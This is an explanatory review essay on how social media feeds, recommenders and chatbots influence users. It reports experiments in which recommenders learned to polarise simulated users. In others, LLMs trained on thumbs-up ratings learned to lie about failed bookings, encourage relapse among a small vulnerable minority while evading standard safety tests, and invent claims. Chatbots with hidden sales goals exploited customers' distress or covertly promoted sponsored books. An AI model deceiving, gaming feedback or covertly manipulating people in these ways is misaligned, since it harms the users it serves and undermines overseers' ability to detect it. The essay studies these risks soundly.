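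The same doubt applies to the project's most recent experiment. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes how a team led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. None of the ten outcomes, which included belief in false claims and polarisation, changed on either platform. But the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a typical Facebook user saw each day, and for some of that time Meta was already filtering everyone's feed. It also covered only sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had caught at least twice. The results are good evidence that removing a few bad posts does little for the average user, but weaker evidence about the 23% of Facebook accounts that received nearly 80% of the material from such sources.

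### Changing the ranking from outside

Researchers can now alter a feed without the platform's permission. Volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts incoming posts and rearranges them before they reach the screen. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, explains that this method is attractive because platforms rarely agree to take part in experiments on themselves.

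*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to compromise. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of the average feed. Feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

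On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did (interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties, which makes a small change sound large. They measured these changes the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts were also about 5 points out of 100 less angry, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier, but these differences had gone by the final survey.

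X's algorithm did not change affective polarisation in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, even though hostile posts can. Moving from a chronological to a ranked feed changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment and news, and some of these changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility. Giglietto's *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, a set of notes on a commentary about their experiment, mentions this difference as a possible reason why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect and the Meta studies did not. X also moderated posts less strictly in 2024 than Facebook did in 2020.

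*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger and much longer experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues invited other researchers to propose rankings that might reduce conflict. They tested three of the proposals and two rankings of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that broke political stereotypes, a fourth chose political posts likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

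Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Stray and colleagues consider this similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, but the comparison is loose because that figure measured only warmth towards opponents. Only two of the rankings had a clear effect on their own, the one that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, and the one that added news. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy between the parties or news knowledge.

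The new rankings did not clearly hurt the platforms' business. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Although the rankings apparently made people a little less hostile, people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the ranking added news or broke stereotypes.

These effects are small, but the method probably understates what a platform could do. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones. More than 17,000 people installed it but only 3,739 answered the last survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that the dropouts differed between groups. Like the advert-removal experiment, this one changed feeds one person at a time, so it missed any effects that spread from person to person. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*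 (2025) points out that users create and distribute content as well as consuming it. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, politicians and journalists might write differently, and people who had become less hostile might share fewer hostile posts.

### Influence that nobody may have intended

Nobody has shown that X meant to make its users more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues say that a feed's effects depend partly on what the platform's owner wants, but they also cite a study in which Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing posts years before Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the shift was a by-product of ranking by engagement, and that the posts that drew the most reactions in this setting happened to be conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed did have nearly five times as many likes on average as those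 in the chronological one.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) shows how ranking can push people towards more extreme articles without anyone choosing that outcome. In the paper's model, each click adds one point to an article's popularity, and the platform can award a bonus if the reader also likes or shares it. At the largest bonus, a click followed by a like is worth 101 points, so one reader who likes an article counts for more than a hundred who only click on it. People with extreme views tend to like and share more, so their favourite articles rise. More moderate readers on the same side then click on those articles more often, because people favour articles near the top. In an experiment with human readers, D'Ignazi and colleagues combined a strong bonus with separate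 rankings for the left, the centre and the right. Readers chose more extreme articles than they did under a ranking with neither feature, and the choices of the left and the right moved further apart.

This explains how engagement can favour extremes, but nothing in the model favours the right over the left. D'Ignazi and colleagues also measured only what people clicked on, so their results don't show whether beliefs changed. Their feedback loop works without any plan to change readers, unlike a system that learns to change its users because doing so improves its results.

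Whether the influence is hidden depends on what users need to know. Anyone who opens "For you" can see that X has chosen the posts, but not whether that selection leans left or right. Gauthier and colleagues compared more than 268,000 posts from each feed and found a difference of about three conservative posts in every hundred, which is too small to notice by scrolling. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

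Susser and colleagues would probably not call X's feed manipulative without evidence of intent. Their test of reasonable assumptions gives a similar answer, because most users assume that the feed shows them posts likely to hold their attention, and they are right if that is all it does. If the owner had secretly tuned it to favour one party, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden, even if the posts and their effect were the same. On Klenk's definition, X could count as a manipulator even without a political aim, if it knew that its ranking shaped opinions and did not care whether it gave people good reasons for them.

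The experiment did not show that the feed bypassed people's judgement or exploited a weakness in it. Someone who reads more about immigration and decides that it matters more may be reasoning sensibly from a skewed selection. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether people who switched to the algorithm were worse informed or reasoned less carefully. The fall in news posts and the rise in activist posts are grounds for concern, but the experiment establishes only political influence, not manipulation. The case for manipulation would be stronger if X knew about the tilt and kept it because it increased engagement.

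A feed designed to reduce hostility might fit the hidden-influence view better, because its designers would intend to change people's attitudes and most users would not notice. Participants in the two browser experiments had agreed to take part, but a platform that made the same change for everyone without telling them would not have their consent. Stray and colleagues accept that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. A platform could answer part of the objection by explaining what its ranking favours and letting people turn it off. But turning it off may not undo the influence, because people who leave a ranked feed keep following the accounts it led them to follow.

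## Systems that learn to change or exploit their users

X's feed shifted opinions, but nobody has shown that its software learned to shift them because doing so increased engagement. If a company rewards a system for clicks or thumbs-up ratings, the system could learn to change or deceive the people who give them, even if nobody asked it to, because doing so may raise its score.

### Thirty days of clicks

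Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each step the software receives a description of the situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the situation changes. Over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that bring the largest total reward in the long run, even when another action would bring more immediately. In a feed, the state could be a record of a user's recent clicks, the action a choice of post, and the reward a click.

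Suppose a user clicks five items a day on an ordinary feed. On a provocative feed, the user clicks only four a day for the first ten days, but by then their tastes have changed and they click seven. Over 30 days, the ordinary feed gets 30 × 5 = 150 clicks and the provocative one gets 10 × 4 + 20 × 7 = 180. A system rewarded for the 30-day total will therefore change the user's tastes if it finds this strategy, while a system rewarded only for today's clicks will not, because provocative items get fewer clicks at first.

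The provocative feed catches up with the ordinary one on day 15, so the ordinary one wins over any shorter time horizon. Designers often set the horizon with a discount, which makes later rewards count for less. In this example, the provocative feed wins if each day's clicks count for 9% less than the previous day's, and narrowly loses if they count for 10% less. The software only has to try both feeds on enough users and keep whichever earned more reward, which requires no plan or concept of taste.

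### Making users easier to serve

A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when software starts to change its users in this way. They call an incentive hidden if the software does not act on it even though doing so would improve its score.

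In one test, Krueger and colleagues used a repeated game in which cooperating loses a player half a point now but gains it a full point at the next step. Software trained only for immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners passed this test. The researchers then ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favoured learners whose earlier choices were paying off, so large groups often cooperated even though each learner was still trained only on immediate reward.

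Companies select in a similar way when they test several versions of a feed and keep the best. In the clicks example, the provocative feed would lose a seven-day test by 28 clicks to 35 but win a 30-day test, even if both versions had trained only on same-day clicks.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where reading about a topic increases a user's interest in it and bored users leave. Adding the selection stage made users' interests change faster and further. The simulation assumed that reading changes interests, so the result shows only how the training method affects the speed and size of the change. As a remedy, they rotated the learners among separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

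Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) named this problem "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Under their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes different choices from those it would have learned if recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. Applying this test does not require evidence of what the designers wanted.

They then trained a recommender on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more partisan, up to a maximum click rate of 75%.

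With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which hardened their views. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used neither strategy on centrists, because they could not be polarised in this simulation.

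A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept producing the harmful strategy even though a harmless one was nearly as good. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since a platform that ruled out such tampering might lose little.

### Putting a price on changed tastes

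*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The method trains a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network infers each user's tastes from those choices and learns how tastes tend to change. Designers can then use it to simulate how users' tastes would change if the new recommender chose the items.

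Carroll and colleagues judge the result by comparing it with changes they consider fairly safe. For example, they compare it with the tastes users had at the start and the tastes they would have developed on a feed of random items. They reduce the recommender's reward when users choose things they would not have valued with these other tastes.

They tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. The scores below show how much the users valued the items they chose.

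| Recommender | By their tastes at the time | By their original tastes | By their tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the short term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its users got no benefit from it when judged by their original tastes. Even the short-term recommender shifted users' tastes considerably, so a short horizon is only a partial safeguard. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, to below the short-term recommender's level. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is a large one for a company that depends on engagement. The penalty worked nearly as well when they trained the recommender on the network's estimates instead of the users' true behaviour. But they had designed the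 simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

A chatbot can do more to a user than reorder posts. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, to please simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Each round of training shifted the model towards replies like the well-rated ones and away from replies like the badly rated ones.

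At first, every simulated user gave what the researchers call gameable feedback, meaning that harmful behaviour could win a good rating. The chatbot learned different tricks in the four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users said they badly wanted to do something such as take drugs or steal. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed and the user could not see the error, it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
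- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. Here the simulated users enjoyed the experience and then rated the chatbot higher, a set-up that Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The original model had done almost none of this, although it gave some bad advice and often agreed with users' political views. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned it too.

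Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers changed the mix of users in the therapy setting. They described most users as independent and a small minority as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and only the minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the minority made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions no longer stated that anyone was gullible. Training led the chatbot to treat vulnerable users differently because this earned more thumbs-up, without any marketer having to list who they were.

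Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users receive harmful replies, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from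 booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

They also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer, so the apparent self-deception or intent may not be real. The result is manipulative on Klenk's definition whether or not it is.

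### Later simulations

Most newer experiments have found similar results, though some are less convincing. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained a similar model on conversations with simulated therapy patients, varying the share who had "biased" views and rated replies accordingly. On a test of deception, the model deceived in 27.9% of cases when none of the patients were biased, 30.5% when a tenth were, 28.8% when a fifth were and 36.5% when all were. Hu and colleagues emphasise the increase when a tenth were biased, but the rate was lower when a fifth were, so the effect of a small minority could be noise.

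The clearest recent result comes from mock trials based on records of London's Old Bailey. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model acting as prosecutor for making a second model, the juror, more confident of guilt. They did not ask for lies, but against a stubborn juror the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Some of these were probably errors, because the trained models also became worse at recognising inventions when asked about them directly. The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulated sales, elections and social media, where small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception.

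A chatbot can also target weaknesses without training on user feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as one about whether money was tight. In one example, an airline customer could choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. A model told to promote the voucher recommended it because the customer was short of money. Twelve models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the goal. One of the newest, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies, so this behaviour is not inevitable. The best detectors recognised exploitative replies with 79% accuracy but did worse on kinds of vulnerability not in their training data.

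### What happened with real users

Nearly all the evidence for learned manipulation comes from simulations. Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on people, which would have been expensive and ethically questionable. But Meta has trained chatbots on real users' reactions.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant to attract heart reactions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them, a rise from about 1.00 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages. The assistant became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also started saying goodbye at odd moments, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

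Saying goodbye too often is a harmless way to game a rating, but it confirms that a deployed system will learn tricks its designers did not want. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be lonely or attached to the chatbot. Han and colleagues broke down the results by type of conversation but not by how vulnerable the users were, so they could not have detected the targeting of vulnerable users that appeared in the simulations.

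Meta took a more cautious route with the characters people can chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that the main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. Meta used predictions of whether users would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. It then compared new versions in seven-day live tests, and the best increased the depth of engagement by 19.4%. Annotators are harder to exploit one by one because the model has no information about them, but their judgements still rewarded engaging replies.

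### From the simulations to a real platform

The argument that systems will learn to change users' tastes depends on platforms rewarding them over a long enough period. Carroll and colleagues called such long-term rewards a growing trend in 2022 and cited work at YouTube and Meta. But long-term results are hard to train on. Han and colleagues caution that predicting whether someone will keep using a service is much harder than predicting whether they will leave a heart. When Williams and colleagues extended the training horizon to as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase much, apparently because the training became unstable, a problem that better methods could solve.

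The chatbots in the simulations did not need to optimise over a long horizon to exploit users. Their conversations lasted one or two turns, and the chatbot that lied about the booking got a thumbs-up straight away. Exploiting a weakness someone already has is therefore a more immediate risk than slowly changing their tastes.

A system must also be able to detect how its choices change people. It can do this without an explicit theory, since the recommender that polarised its simulated users received only counts of recommendations and clicks. But those users changed predictably within 30 recommendations, and nothing else influenced them. The effect of one post on real people is harder to detect because it is tiny compared with the effects of news, friends and chance, though a large platform has a great many users to learn from.

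A lasting change in someone's clicks may not mean that their tastes have changed. Suppose a platform runs a brief trial in which it shows everyone more cookery videos, and some people turn out to like them. The recommender detects this and keeps showing them cookery after the trial ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) attributes lasting effects to the software updating its estimate of what a user likes, and that user may have liked cookery all along.

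*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that people who are aware of a feed's influence can limit it by consuming less. This protects only people who notice the influence, and most participants in the browser experiment on X did not.

### Which changes are wrong?

If the clicks example used opera instead of provocative items, the user would find it hard going for ten days, then come to love it and click seven items a day. The click numbers would be identical, but most people would call this an education. A reward based on clicks treats both cases the same, as does a rule against changing people's tastes. Krueger and colleagues therefore want to remove the incentive to change people without preventing changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

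A random feed is not a neutral baseline for drawing the line, because it reflects whatever people upload most. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a budget that limits how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. It still measures that movement against a baseline, and acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and on the person's stage of development. Because a budget limits only the size of a change, it would also treat the opera lover and the newly angry user alike, and would allow a small push at a bad moment.

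These difficulties mostly concern slow changes in taste. We don't need a baseline to see that it is wrong for a system to tell a traveller that a failed booking has gone through, or to encourage someone to start drinking again because they are likely to give the advice a thumbs-up.

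## A shopping chatbot that promotes sponsored books

A company can instruct a chatbot to sell something, without waiting for it to learn manipulation from users' feedback. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on people choosing an e-book. When the chatbot had instructions to promote certain books, 61.2% of people picked one of them, compared with 26.8% when it only listed them first, and most people noticed no bias.

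### Five ways to promote a book

The participants were 2,012 Americans who read e-books in a typical week. They browsed a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, priced from $2.99 to $10, and chose one to receive after the study. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books participants saw to be sponsored, but didn't tell them. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

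One group used an ordinary search page with ten books to a page and two sponsored ones at the top. The other four groups used a chatbot that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2. For each search, the chatbot found the five closest matches in the catalogue, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row. The four versions worked as follows:

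- **Chat placement:** the sponsored book came first, but every book had its ordinary catalogue description.
- **Persuasion:** the model wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the model pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
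- **Subtle persuasion:** the model had to promote the sponsored book without raising suspicion, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
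| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the search page. But the search page hardly influenced anyone, since its rate of 22.4% is not clearly different from chance. Chat placement is the better comparison because both groups used the same kind of chatbot. Persuasion led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than chat placement did (interval 25 to 43). This is a very large effect, and it did not differ significantly between the five models. Without persuasion, replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference.

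The experiment did not include a chatbot designed to honestly recommend the book that best suited each person. People who ask for advice often take it, so an honest chatbot might also have led many of them to its first choice. The 34 points therefore measure how far people follow a chatbot's recommendation, but not how much of that depended on unfair methods.

### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

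To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues looked for eleven strategies in the descriptions, six that promoted a book and five that disparaged it. Three language models coded the descriptions, and a strategy counted only if all three detected it. Their coding closely matched that of two human coders on a sample.

In the persuasion group, the models used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They were also 65 points more likely to link a sponsored book to the person's stated tastes and 33 points more likely to cite its popularity. Claims about a book's reception that nobody could check against the catalogue, such as that critics consider it a must-read, were 43 points more common for sponsored books. Provably false praise, such as an inflated rating, was rare and only 3 points more common. In the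 labelled version, the models sometimes presented sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

The models described the other books less favourably. They were 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings, such as "not for everyone", and 42 points more likely to give a flat description with no reason to read the book. The coders also looked for unfavourable comparisons with another book, unverifiable criticism and provably false criticism. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

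Criticising the other books seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored one. If a model added caveats to all the other books but not to the sponsored one, the person was about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book than if it treated them all alike. The difference was 19 points when the model described only the other books flatly, and 12 points when it linked only the sponsored book to the person's tastes. These are associations, because the models chose their own strategies. For example, someone who describes their tastes at length gives the model more information to use in its recommendations, and may also be more open to advice.

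The chatbots had no stored profiles, so all of this personalisation came from what people typed while shopping. A company could do the same without buying data or tracking people across websites.

Hiding the aim made the models less effective at promoting sponsored books. In the subtle version, they linked sponsored books to personal taste, relative to the other books, about half as often as in the stronger version. They also nearly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions. People chose sponsored books 20.5 percentage points less often than under the stronger persuasion, but still 13.8 points more often than with chat placement.

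### What people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy was the share of those picks that were sponsored, so someone who picked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The 17.9% in the persuasion group therefore reflects both the 22.3% of people who reported any bias and the roughly 80% of the books they named that were sponsored. Most people missed the promotion, but those who noticed it usually knew which book the chatbot was promoting. With subtle persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, not clearly more than the 11.7% on the search page. The books that people on the search page named were little better than guesses.

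The score for labelled persuasion is harder to interpret. Six in ten people in this group reported no bias, although the researchers had warned them and the labels were on the screen. Some may have overlooked the labels, but others may have seen them and decided that an openly sponsored recommendation was not biased. Because the question was about bias rather than sponsorship, 35.1% probably understates how many people saw the labels.

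### Why the label did so little

People chose sponsored books 5.7 pp less often with the warning and labels than without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the interval runs from a fall of 15.2 pp to a rise of 3.8 pp, so labels might help a fair amount or not at all. The comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the two groups took part in separate studies about three weeks apart. Labels clearly did not come close to cancelling the persuasion, since people still chose sponsored books 28.6 pp more often than with chat placement.

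Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. The label also appeared only on the sponsored book, while the most effective strategies they found seem to have worked by making rival books less appealing. Someone who sees "Sponsored" can discount the praise beside it, but nothing marks a lukewarm description of the next book as part of the same promotion. Warnings about political microtargeting failed in a similar way.

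A more informative notice would state that the chatbot had instructions to make one book sound better than the other four, but nobody in this experiment saw one. Even with a perfect notice, people would still lack a fair description of the other books.

On Susser and colleagues' account, the unlabelled chatbot manipulated people because it hid its purpose from them while they thought they were getting advice. Labels remove much of that secrecy. On Noggle's account, the labelled chatbot still manipulates people if it draws their attention away from good alternatives or gives them unfounded beliefs about a book's reception.

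### A book or a dollar

The researchers offered people $1 to give up the book they had chosen, to see whether they valued it. They then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again.

| | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 pp |
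| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 pp |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 pp |
| Subtle persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 pp |

The first column shows no significant differences, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of "genuine conviction". This goes too far, because most participants did not want their book very much, whether or not a chatbot had steered them to it. Nearly two-thirds took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and when a pilot offered $2, almost everyone took it.

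The dollar test could also miss a real loss. Suppose someone would have chosen a book worth $5 to them, but the chatbot steers them to one worth $2. They have lost $3 of value but would still turn down $1. A better test would be to ask people how much they would pay for several of the books, including the ones they had passed over. People in every group rated how well their book suited them at about 3.8 out of 5, which suggests that any loss was small, although they gave that rating before reading the book.

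The second decision offers some evidence of regret. In the persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book (about one in six) switched to the dollar. In the search page group, 10 of 133 (about one in thirteen) did so. These figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book, so regret may have been more common among those the chatbot had steered.

However, the explanation also put people off in the chat placement group, where the model had not tried to persuade anyone. The further drop of about 2 pp in the persuasion groups could be due to chance. Some people may have been reacting to the news that they had taken part in a study of AI manipulation, not to anything wrong with the book. (The researchers later paid participants the price of their book because they could not deliver the e-books, but nobody knew this when choosing.)

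The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the chatbot influenced people's choices, but weak evidence that it harmed them. Every book came from a list of readers' favourites, and the chatbot offered the closest matches to each request, so the alternatives were fairly good substitutes. Nobody spent their own money. The same amount of steering would be much more serious with loans. If a chatbot moved 34 in every 100 borrowers to a loan that cost them $300 more, the average loss would be about $100 per person who asked for advice. People might compare loans more carefully than free e-books, which would reduce the effect. But real advertisers would also choose whom to approach, which could increase it, whereas these researchers assigned sponsorship at random.

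### How ChatGPT chooses its adverts

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called adverts a "last resort". By 21 October, ChatGPT adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The adverts appear on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, usually in a labelled box below an answer.

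The conversation is the main source of data for choosing adverts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how software turns the conversation's context into search queries and embeddings to find possible adverts, while a language model interprets the chat and suggests candidates. The final choice depends on factors such as relevance and advertisers' bids. For example, someone looking for recipes may see an advert for grocery delivery.

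OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists the other data ChatGPT can use to choose adverts. It can always use basic context such as a person's general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, stored memories of the person and their reactions to earlier adverts. Users can turn personalisation off, but they will still see adverts based on the current chat. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but never the conversations.

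The terms are stricter in Europe. Personalised adverts were not part of the initial launch in the European Economic Area, and OpenAI's privacy policy for the EU requires consent for them. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, adverts based on the current chat do not need consent.

Advertisers can also upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers to reach particular ChatGPT users, as Cox (2026) reported in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* after placing test adverts. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can aim adverts at a list, though advertisers can use smaller lists to exclude people. The minimum makes it hard to single out one person by name, but the system can still reach someone at a vulnerable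 moment, because the conversation can reveal that moment without a list.

OpenAI does not allow political adverts or place any adverts near conversations about sensitive topics, such as personal health, mental health and politics. Its examples do not include money troubles. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) noted that OpenAI began to accept some health and finance advertisers in August and had changed its rules four times since March. Whether someone who asks about unpaid bills could see an advert for an expensive loan therefore depends on how OpenAI applies rules that are still changing.

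ChatGPT matches adverts to queries that OpenAI's system writes, and OpenAI has no plans to show advertisers which prompts led to an advert, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. This protects users' privacy, but it means an honest lender could not check whether its adverts were reaching people in distress.

### Google, Meta and the shops

Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* recounts Google's announcement in October 2024 that it would put adverts in AI Overviews, the summaries it writes above search results. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and adverts they see in its other apps. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking might then see an advert for boots on Instagram, and would have less reason to connect it with the conversation than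 if it had appeared below the assistant's answer.

Amazon, eBay and Walmart have built their own shopping assistants. An assistant built by a retailer has a conflict of interest even if it shows no adverts, because the retailer may earn more from one product than another.

Chatbots that sell no adverts can also leak conversation data to advertising companies. In *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, Rijo (2026) reported that researchers at IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found that six of nine chatbots sent chat titles or chat links to outside trackers. When users rejected cookies, 80.8% of the outside services stayed active. A title alone can reveal that someone is asking about debt or divorce.

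### Whether adverts may shape the answers

OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers cannot change or rank the responses, and the chatbot has no access to the adverts unless a user shares one with it. The system that picks adverts may read ChatGPT's answers, but it is not supposed to pass information back to the chatbot.

If OpenAI keeps this promise, its standard adverts are closer to chat placement than to the versions in which the model itself promoted the sponsored books. We could then infer little about ChatGPT today from the 61.2% figure. It shows what OpenAI could gain by dropping the separation, or what a competitor could gain by having no such rule.

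In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a newer format that is closer to the persuasion experiment. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as agents that people can talk to after clicking on an advert. The commercial purpose is much clearer than it was in the unlabelled experiment, because people have chosen to talk to a business. But they reach the agent from an assistant they may trust for impartial advice, and labelled persuasion worked nearly as well as unlabelled persuasion. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment on these agents.

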